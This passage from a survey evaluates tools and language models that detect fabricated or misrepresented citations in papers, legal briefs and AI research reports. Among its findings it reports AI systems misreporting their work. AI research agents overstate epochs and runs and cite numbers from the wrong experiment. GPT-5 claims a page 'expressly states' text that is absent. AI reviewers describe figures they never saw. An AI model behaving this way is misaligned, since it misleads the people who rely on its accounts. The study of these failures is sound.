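| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May) | 75.2% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (September) | 90.6% | 15.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (May) | 78.1% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
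| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (September) | 91.6% | 16.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 55.1% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 75.9% |

The detection rates differ by much less than the false positive rates among the models in the lower half of the table.

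The two Claude models changed a lot between May and September, although the model names, prompt and settings stayed the same. Opus's false positive rate doubled. The companies or the services that host the models can change what runs behind a name, so a conference that picks a checker in spring may be using a different one by autumn. In a smaller test with four models, rephrasing the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking barely changed.

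Most models detected nearly all the easy fabrications. Swapped author lists and slightly altered titles were the hardest, because a model can detect them only if it has memorized the exact bibliographic details. GPT-5.1 detected 44.8 percent of the swapped author lists and 57.7 percent of the altered titles.

Most of these errors are artificial, so the researchers also used references that ChatGPT had written for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Walters and Wilder had checked these references by hand for a 2023 study. The resulting set has 172 genuine and 169 faulty references, all to journal articles. Sonnet flagged 86.5 percent of the faulty references and 5.8 percent of the genuine ones. It caught 94 percent of the faulty references from the older GPT-3.5 but only 58 percent of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer papers, and more of its errors were subtle, such as wrong authors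 on real papers. If that trend has continued, detection rates measured on old chatbots' references will be too high for new ones.

### Searches, rare fabrications and new papers

An agentic checker is a language model that searches databases or the web over several steps before it gives a verdict. In HALLMARK, allowing up to five lookups per reference raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, but also raised its false positive rate from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. Sonnet with bibtex-updater as a tool caught 99.0 percent of fabrications but wrongly flagged 43.1 percent of genuine references, more than three times its rate without the tool in the same month.

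Kim and colleagues blame the false positives on how the models used the searches. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is the worst rule in the earlier table. The problem is therefore avoidable. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater had a false positive rate of 47.0 percent on the machine-learning references but only 4.5 percent on the ChatGPT set, where the genuine references were well-indexed journal articles. It declined to judge 22 of the 341 references in that set.

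The second failure, explained in the previous section, is that precision falls sharply when fabrications are rare. This problem is worst for small models. Four versions of Qwen3 small enough to run locally flagged more than 95 percent of all references, genuine or not, usually with a stated confidence of 95 percent. An editor who chose one to save money would have to check almost every reference by hand.

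For the hypothetical conference with 200,000 references, the software would cost far less than the 2,940 hours of work needed to settle Sonnet's flags. At list prices from May 2026, the researchers estimate about $3 per thousand references for Sonnet alone and $13.25 for Sonnet with bibtex-updater. That would be about $600 or $2,650 for the whole conference.

The third failure is that models tend to flag real papers as invented when those papers are too new to be in their training data. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged more than 59 percent of the genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. Authors often cite recent work, so a reviewer's list of suspect citations could fill up with the newest real references.

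Sonnet and Opus held steady, but it isn't clear why. They may be better at detecting when they lack information, or their training data, which is among the most recent in the group, may have included these papers. Recent training data alone does not explain the result, because GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, still flagged 41.3 percent of the new papers.

Reminding the models of their knowledge cutoff and telling them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt had mixed results. GPT-5.1 stopped calling real references fake, but it answered "uncertain" for 94 percent of the new references and 53 percent of the old ones. Sonnet's answers were more useful. In a July 2026 run, its false positive rate on new papers fell from 18.6 to 9.7 percent, and it declined to judge 49 percent of the new references but only 9 percent of the old ones. The references that a model declined to judge would still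 need a search or a person to check them.

### Asking a second model

In the HALLMARK results, two models often made the same mistake. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict on 894 of the 1,119 references, and 274 of those shared verdicts (31 percent) were wrong. Most of these errors were genuine references that both models had flagged, and 30 were fabrications that both had missed.

Agreement between two models means more when they differ in how often they flag. The researchers compared all pairs of the twelve models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They grouped the models into those that flag rarely and those that flag often. Kappa averaged 0.54 for pairs in the same group and 0.34 for pairs from different groups, so checking with a second, similar model adds little. Stated confidence does not help much either,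 at least for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose median confidence was 95 percent whether they were right or wrong.

### The cascade

A cascade is a checker with two stages. The first test uses few resources and settles the clear cases, and the second uses more but runs only on the uncertain ones. In Kim and colleagues' version, bibtex-updater looks up every reference, and a language model with search tools examines those that bibtex-updater cannot settle.

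On the main portion of the test, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet, which classified 151 as fabricated and 2 as genuine and left 84 undecided. If the undecided references count as fabricated, this cascade of the two tools has a detection rate of 99.0 percent (it missed 6 of 606 fabrications) and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent (it wrongly flagged 19 of 513 genuine references). These figures date from September 21, 2026. On a second portion of 831 references, the detection rate was the same and the false positive rate was 5.8 percent. If 2 percent of references were fabricated, between a quarter and a third of the cascade's flags would be correct, compared with about a tenth of Sonnet's alone.

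The researchers call this an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. Some of the test's categories match the program's checks, so bibtex-updater may do worse on fabrications that other people collected. The researchers therefore leave bibtex-updater and the cascade out of their ranking.

The test also gives little evidence of how well a language model can tell genuine references from fabricated ones in the second stage. Sonnet cleared only 2 of the 237 references that reached it, so flagging all 237 without using Sonnet would have added at most two false alarms. GPT-5.1 in the same role cleared 11, and the reported error rates imply that at least ten of those were fabricated. The language model contributed little beyond the first stage because more than half the references in the test were fabricated, and almost everything the first stage could not confirm was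 among them. In a real batch of submissions, more of the uncertain references would be genuine, and the language model would have to distinguish them from the fabricated ones.

### Other tests and other results

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own citation checker with general-purpose models and a commercial checker from GPTZero, a company known for software that detects AI-written text. The researchers built two test sets. One has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that they altered or had models invent. The other has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. Their checker first looks in a store of references it has already verified, then searches the web, and uses Google Scholar and similar sources only if the first two steps are inconclusive. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

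| Checker | Altered or invented: detection / false positives | Real manuscripts: detection / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own | 97.1% / 3.8% | 95.1% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% / 14.2% | 75.2% / 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% / 17.4% | 72.4% / 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% / 0% | 78.4% / 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% / 93.8% | 74.7% / 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references as fabricated in the first set but flagged 1,379 in the second. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged more in the first set than in the second. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets as consistent, citing a statistical test that shows GPTZero detects fabrications equally well in both. That test leaves out the genuine references, where the results diverge. The results may diverge partly because the general-purpose models did not reliably search when told to, and the researchers could not see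 what evidence the models had used.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), from the German social science institute GESIS, compares five free tools, tested on the same three documents in mid-2026. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from those documents by hand and found 33 problematic ones.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
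|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged at least 28 percent of the genuine references. The order of the top three could easily change with another sample, especially since 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of computational linguistics conferences, which may have hurt its results. In many cases the tools had to start from whole documents, so the results include extraction and parsing errors that HALLMARK avoids by supplying references already split into fields. An editor working from PDFs will probably see results closer to the GESIS figures than to HALLMARK's.

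Khajavi and colleagues built a test set for CiteCheck from 982 real physics citations. They left 356 unchanged, used GPT-4o-mini to introduce small errors into 300, and had it turn the other 326 into citations of papers that do not exist. CiteCheck searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, with a web search as a last resort, and a language model then scores how well the citation matches the closest record. The researchers used 190 citations to set the cut-off scores and tested on the other 792. CiteCheck correctly classified 88.9 percent of those 792 as unchanged, slightly altered or fabricated.

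CiteCheck's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, averaged 88.7 out of 100 over the three classes. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 68.7 from memory and 81.2 with web search. Search improved Sonnet's score here, whereas in HALLMARK it mainly increased the number of flags. The physics citations may have been easier to find, since 85 percent of the originals were on arXiv.

Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker in July 2026 on the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations that Ansari had classified. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified", so its detection rate is 94 percent if "partial" counts as a flag and 66 percent if it doesn't. The test contained no genuine references, so it cannot measure the false positive rate, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The sample also favours the software because it contains only fabrications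 that GPTZero's checker had already flagged and a person had then confirmed.

Sakai and colleagues report that HalluCiteChecker found the fabricated citations they had identified in earlier work on conference papers, but they give no error rates. The only error rate here is from the GESIS comparison, where HalluCiteChecker missed 15 of 33 fabricated citations.

These tools can't be fairly ranked by their best scores, because the scores come from different tests. AtomGPT's 94 percent was measured only on fabricated citations, CiteCheck's 88.9 percent on sorting physics citations into three classes, and the cascade's 99.0 percent on a test that its developers wrote. Kim and colleagues also score undecided references differently across tools. They leave them out for a language model, count them as genuine for bibtex-updater on its own, and count them as fabricated for the cascade. A fair comparison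 would run every tool on the same documents in the same month, as the GESIS researchers did, but with many more references.

### Does a wrong venue make a citation fabricated?

The tests also define a fabricated citation differently. Suppose an author cites a real paper with the right title and authors but lists the conference as ICML instead of NeurIPS. HALLMARK counts this as fabricated. So does CiteAudit, which requires every field to match the record, apart from ordinary differences between a preprint and its published version. CiteCheck would call it a minor error, and HalluCiteChecker would let it pass because it compares only titles. Ignoring the wrong venue is therefore a mistake under one definition and correct under another. When Kim and colleagues rescored their results so that flags on four types of inaccurate citation to real works counted as false positives, bibtex-updater alone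 beat the cascade.

There are reasonable arguments both for and against counting a wrong venue as fabrication. A wrong venue can be a sign that a language model reproduced a paper's details imperfectly, and it makes the source harder to find. But people also copy old preprint details or confuse two conferences, and an editor who calls that fabrication accuses a named author of something much worse than carelessness. The narrow definition, which excludes these errors, seems better for deciding penalties, and the broad one for listing corrections to send to the author.

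The software also scores much higher under the narrow definition. CiteCheck's F1 was 98.3 for papers that did not exist and 81.7 for real papers with wrong details. Wrong details are harder to detect partly because the software has to tell real errors from harmless differences, such as a shortened author list. Kim and colleagues published their results by type of error, so a conference that settles on a definition can recalculate the scores before it chooses a checker.

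## Tests of software that checks whether a source supports the claim

To catch a misrepresented source, software has to isolate the claim, fetch the source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

### Why reading is harder than looking up

Writers put one citation after several sentences, so it is often unclear which claim the citation supports. The program that Onweller and colleagues built to check web-research reports assigns such a citation to every earlier sentence in the passage that has none of its own. This can attribute to a source statements that the writer took from somewhere else. Language models also have trouble matching claims to citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a model asked to alter only the claim attached to one citation often changed text that belonged to other citations.

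The software cannot fetch a cited page that has disappeared, sits behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors. A failed fetch is no evidence for or against the claim, and *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, tells its checker not to treat one as a contradiction.

Next, the checker has to find the relevant passage in a source that may run to dozens of pages. Lawyers make this easier by citing the exact page (a pincite), but scientific authors seldom do.

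Checking whether a source supports a claim rarely gives as clear an answer as looking up whether the source exists. A source may back only half of a sentence, which counts as partial support under the *CompareDR* rules. In law, the answer also depends on more than the passage itself. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority supports a claim only for a particular jurisdiction, date, forum and stage of the proceedings. An opinion can contain the exact rule quoted and still be useless because a later court overruled it. Experts disagree even on simpler questions. When three legal analysts judged the same ten citations from briefs for Verma, all three agreed on eight.

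### How often chatbots invent cases

Before testing checkers, Liu and colleagues at Princeton measured how much fabrication there was to catch. They collected real filings that contained AI fabrications, wrote 92 prompts that could have produced those filings, and gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. One prompt is a request for an objection, with relevant cases, to a recommendation that a woman not be allowed to sue without paying court fees.

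The best generation's rate of 1.23 percent is about one fabricated citation in 81, and GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent is about one in 15. If fabrications occurred independently, the best model would produce at least one in 22 percent of briefs with 20 citations, and GPT-5.1 would in 74 percent. Fabrications probably cluster, so fewer briefs would contain any. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

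The rate also depends on the kind of source the model has to cite. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and precedents that language models mentioned in their exam answers. The models got 66.9 percent of the precedents and 14.8 percent of the laws wrong, including real sources that they misquoted. The difference fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, since the main legal codes presumably appear in the training text far more often than most individual decisions.

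### The LePhantomCite test

To test checkers, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots. The researchers planted five kinds of error in the briefs. The other 300 excerpts come from an older collection of language models' statements about what a case decided, and the researchers checked these on Westlaw. The full set contains 1,107 faulty passages.

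Five models checked 390 of the excerpts as agents, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. They could look up citations in CourtListener (a free database of American court opinions), search the web, and open and search the opinions they found. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table gives detection rates for three of the six systems.

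| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Random numbers in a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | Changed words inside the quotation marks | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
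| Misrepresented source | A changed account of what the court decided | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **All errors** | | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| **Precision** | | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

Without tools, GPT-5 detected far fewer of the errors (58.2 percent), at a slightly lower precision. When it had tools, it spent more than a third of its steps searching inside opinions it had already found. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, spent almost half of its steps looking up citations, which cannot reveal an altered quotation.

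GPT-5 and Claude Code suit different users. For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. GPT-5 therefore raises roughly five more false alarms for each extra error it catches. Each extra catch takes about 24 minutes of checking if a person can settle a false alarm in five minutes, and more than two hours if settling it means reading an opinion for half an hour. A lawyer checking a brief before signing it might accept that extra work, but a clerk who screens hundreds of filings probably could not. Liu and colleagues put Claude Code first because it has the higher F1 score, 68.8 against 55.0, but F1 gives precision and detection equal weight, which few users would do.

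Both systems would have lower precision on ordinary filings, because LePhantomCite has almost one planted error per excerpt and most real briefs have far fewer.

The perfect scores on nonexistent citations also make the checkers look better than they are. The researchers invented the names of the law reports, so a checker that recognised the real series could reject the citation without searching. The *Varghese* citation in *Mata* gave a real page in a real series. This test would count it as a wrong case name, an error that Claude Code missed about one time in six.

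Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276, and quoting a court as writing "jurisdiction over all" when it had written "jurisdiction of all". The researchers corrected their answer key accordingly.

### Missing cases, step limits and page numbers

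Some of the false alarms, especially from the weaker models, came from a gap in the CourtListener database. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs had no match there. Most of these used Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. The researchers never altered such citations, so any flag on one was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of the 132 such citations in the test, GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent, and Claude Code flagged about 11 percent.

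GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it checked other sources. For example, it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, but a web search found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the other document being reliable. As fabricated citations spread through court filings, a checker could confirm one fabrication with another. Claude Code usually searched for the text of the opinion instead. Finding the text is better evidence that the case exists, but it does not verify the number.

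GPT-5's missed errors had other causes. In 36.7 percent of them, it used up its 30 steps before it had verified the citation. It wasted many steps on repeated searches. In about 40 percent of the excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, often because it kept searching after a dead end when it should have classified the citation as false. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched again with slightly different words, found nothing and then treated its first result as uncertain. Another 30.6 percent of the misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. More steps would help with some of these misses, but the step limit would be a bigger problem with full briefs, which contain far more citations than the excerpts.

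Wrong page numbers are partly due to limited access to the official page breaks, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. GPT-5 sometimes found the page number in another source on the web.

Paid access solves much of this, but it is expensive for someone without a lawyer. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free, but it doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

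Canada has a simpler system. CanLII, a nonprofit that the country's law societies maintain, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say in 2025 that checking whether an AI-supplied case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge could not fairly expect the same of a self-represented litigant. Software benefits less, because CanLII did not allow automated agents to use it, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson noted in a May 2026 blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

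### Models that have the page and still miss the error

The same blog post attributed GPT-5's failures on page numbers entirely to lack of access. Verma's experiment suggests that this is only part of the problem, because the models received the text of the cited page and still missed many errors.

Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs and corrupted some of them in three ways. The easiest errors were made by replacing the case with one from an unrelated document. Harder ones, possible only for the opinions, were made by substituting another case cited nearby in the same document. For the hardest, Verma kept the case and changed only the page. Verma then gave 14 model configurations the passage and the cited text and prompted them to judge whether the citation was on point and explain why.

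The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases and 74 to 93 percent of the nearby ones. But they caught only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Verma suggests briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but did not test this.

In one example, an opinion quotes a rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" from a case about the financing of a Trump casino. Verma changed the correct page, 364, to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that does not appear on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. A reviewer who reads the explanation but not the page would be more confident in a bad citation.

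Many of these errors could have been caught without a language model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page number in the citation for a passage with a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92 percent of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors if it allowed for the brackets and omissions that lawyers add to quotations. Paraphrased claims still require judgement.

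In a stricter prompt, Verma then told the models to look for quoted words, to ignore mere similarity of topic, and to say that a page "expressly states" something only if it does. The table shows the detection rate for wrong pages, followed by the false positive rate on genuine citations.

| Model | Opinions, standard prompt | Opinions, strict prompt | Briefs, standard prompt | Briefs, strict prompt |
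|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% / 4.1% | 51.5% / 5.1% | 54.0% / 5.4% | 77.3% / 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% / 11.0% | 67.7% / 13.7% | 82.7% / 11.9% | 89.2% / 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% / 13.1% | 73.2% / 19.5% | 82.0% / 14.4% | 89.0% / 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% / 11.9% | 77.9% / 36.4% | 74.8% / 12.0% | 91.0% / 36.7% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, good or bad, but no better at distinguishing the two. That holds for twelve of the fourteen configurations, whose ratio of detection rate to false positive rate fell on both opinions and briefs. The exceptions are Opus 4.6, whose ratio rose from 8.9 to 10.1 on opinions and from 10.0 to 10.9 on briefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ratio fell on opinions but rose slightly on briefs, from 3.5 to 3.7.

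Opus may be the most useful model to a reviewer with little time, even though it had the lowest detection rate for wrong pages in opinions and the second-lowest in briefs. If 5 percent of the citations in a set of briefs had a wrong page, about 36 percent of Opus's flags under the strict prompt would be correct, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.4.

Some of Verma's labels are wrong because the changed page happens to support the claim. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the labels 84 to 88 percent of the time, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher. The test also leaves out the misrepresentations that do the most damage in court, such as citing a case for a rule that it criticises. Verma's preliminary experiments suggest these may be even harder to detect.

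### Commercial legal research tools since 2024

Lawyers who want to avoid invented cases often use the AI tools built into Westlaw and Lexis. These tools search a legal database and have a language model answer from the results, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The best-known test of them, Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), put more than 200 questions, fixed in advance, to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. Westlaw's tool answered only 42 percent of them accurately. Even with a database of real cases, a tool can misstate the law. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

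Those figures are for tools that are now out of date. According to LLRX, Lexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw released its CoCounsel in August 2025.

The closest thing to a successor is *VLAIR* (October 2025), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. Vals AI put 200 American legal research questions to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the AI products scored 78 to 81 percent. They lost some of the remaining marks for incomplete answers, so the shortfall cannot be compared with Stanford's error rates. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their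 sources.

The results may also make the industry look better than it is, because Vals lets companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears in the comparison.

For *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and a French-language civil code from Luxembourg. They split each answer into separate claims and measured the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support. That share ranged from 8.3 percent to 48.3 percent and varied with both the model and the search method. GPT-5's rate on the GDPR was 20.1 percent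 with keyword search and 36.2 percent with a search that matches meaning.

These rates may be unreliable. The researchers also report the share of answers with a claim that the evidence contradicts, which should never exceed the share with any unsupported claim, but does in five of their sixteen comparisons. In GPT-5's best result, for example, 8.3 percent of answers have an unsupported claim, but 16.6 percent have a contradicted one. At least one of the two measures must therefore work differently from its description.

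The evidence on the current Westlaw and Lexis tools is anecdotal, so it shows that errors still happen but not how often. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the two companies' assistants whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. An answer might cite a real case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says." beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* recounts *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), another federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

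### Research agents that cite the web

Unlike legal tools, which search a curated database, research agents write reports from whatever they find on the open web. In Onweller and colleagues' test, a program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left it uncertain.

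| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer who clicks a link and skims the page would approve nearly all of these citations. The difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini shows up only when the reviewer compares the specific fact with the text.

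Extra searching harmed some models more than others. GPT-5.4's support rate fell by 62 percentage points as its limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only 22, from 80 to 58 percent. The paper's abstract gives the average of these two drops, "approximately 42%". More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they combine many sources, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test the cause. Another possible explanation is that longer reports contain more difficult claims.

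The success rates are less certain than implied by their decimal places. The study describes 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests each model answered only 30. The researchers calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often it was wrong. Verma's results show that such a judge can approve unsupported claims and reject supported ones.

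Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In another, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. The tests divide claims and judge partial support in different ways, so none of these figures can be taken as the general error rate of research agents.

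### Numbers from the wrong experiment

When AI agents run their own experiments, the source to check is a folder of result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a test in which nine agents each worked on fifteen research problems. Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched the result the paper described, and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 were in the agent's files but stood for something else. One paper reported a timer reading of 1.57 seconds as a result in quantum computing. Others gave a standard deviation as an error rate, or credited the proposed method with the baseline's number.

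The other six numbers were missing from the files, but the researchers do not call them fabricated, because an agent may compute a value without saving it.

A simple search of the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones in the researchers' two samples. So they built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the file:

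score = (words in common) / (√(words in either) × √(words around the claim))

Suppose the claim has nine relevant words around it, the file entry has four, and three appear in both. That makes ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and accepts the original number only if it scores higher than all ten. This guards against coincidental matches in files full of similar values.

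The researchers compared the checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which they gave the same text and the three best-matching file entries. Neither had been tuned on the 129 numbers in this comparison.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Word-matching checker | 51 | 6 |
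| Both Opus and the checker | 51 | 1 |

Opus and the checker were equally precise, and each was correct on 89 percent of the numbers it accepted. Opus wrongly accepted more numbers mainly because it accepted more overall. The two methods seldom made the same mistake, which makes the last row the most useful. The researchers suggest letting the checker approve what it can, then using a language model to sort the rest for human review. This would leave people far fewer numbers to trace.

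In the researchers' final test sample, 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker did not approve were correct, so a lack of approval alone is not a reason to suspect a number. An editor who rejected papers on that basis would mostly be rejecting them for having several numbers in a sentence or uninformative labels in a file.

The checker approved 76 percent of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63 percent from another, but only 8 to 17 percent from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this gap as a real difference in how well the numbers can be traced, because the checker recognised about half of the correct numbers both for the second OpenAI agent and for the rest. But a checker that recognises only half of the correct numbers cannot rightly approve more than half of all numbers, and this one approved 63 percent of the second agent's. The labelled sample for that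 agent had only 34 correct numbers, and the checker probably reads the agent's files more easily than the sample suggests. Some of the gap between agents may therefore come from how they label their files.

The check requires the agent's complete working files, which the test's organisers had published. A journal that receives only the finished paper cannot run it.

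## Tests of detecting bad reasoning and invented justifications

A spurious justification can survive a perfect citation check. It can take three forms, and each needs different evidence to expose.

A conclusion may not follow from its premises, even if they are true. In a hypothetical brief for a tenant who fell on a broken stair, her lawyer cites a real case in which the court made a landlord pay for injuries from a defect he knew about. The lawyer also attaches a genuine complaint that the tenant's landlord received a month before the fall, and concludes that he must pay. But the complaint was about the heating, so it doesn't show that he knew about the stair.

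The author may describe work that never happened. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from papers by AI research agents. One agent claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when it had run 320, according to the logs, and another claimed ten repeat runs when it had done nine. A lawyer does the same thing by writing "a search found no contrary authority" without having searched.

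The stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Suppose a city officer wants to refuse a street vendor's permit because a neighbour complained, which the rules don't allow. The officer asks a chatbot for an acceptable reason, then writes that the stall would leave too little room on the pavement. That may be true, and it may be a valid ground for refusal. Somebody would detect the problem only by noticing that the officer approved other stalls of the same size on equally narrow pavements.

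### What AI reviewers find when researchers plant errors

In the August 2026 audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi tested whether models notice contradictions within a paper. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and left the contradicting evidence in place so that a careful reader could catch each one. For example, an abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5-fold when the results show 2.25-fold, or call an improvement significant at p = 0.08, although the usual cut-off is 0.05. Two openly available models, whose training data ended before the conference deadline, reviewed the papers. A language model then judged whether each review identified the location and nature of each error.

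| Detection rate | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Contradictory number | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All errors** | 18% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| **All errors, prompt demands verification** | 25% | 25% | 22% | 16% |

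Overall, the models caught 12.1 percent of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2 percent when the prompt told them to verify. The second prompt named the comparisons to make, such as numbers in the abstract against those in the tables, but even with this strong hint, the models missed 78 percent of the errors. Alharbi does not report how many false alarms the models raised, and some of the improvement may come from flagging more. Half of the text-only reviews also described figures the model had never received, so the models were themselves giving accounts of work they had not done.

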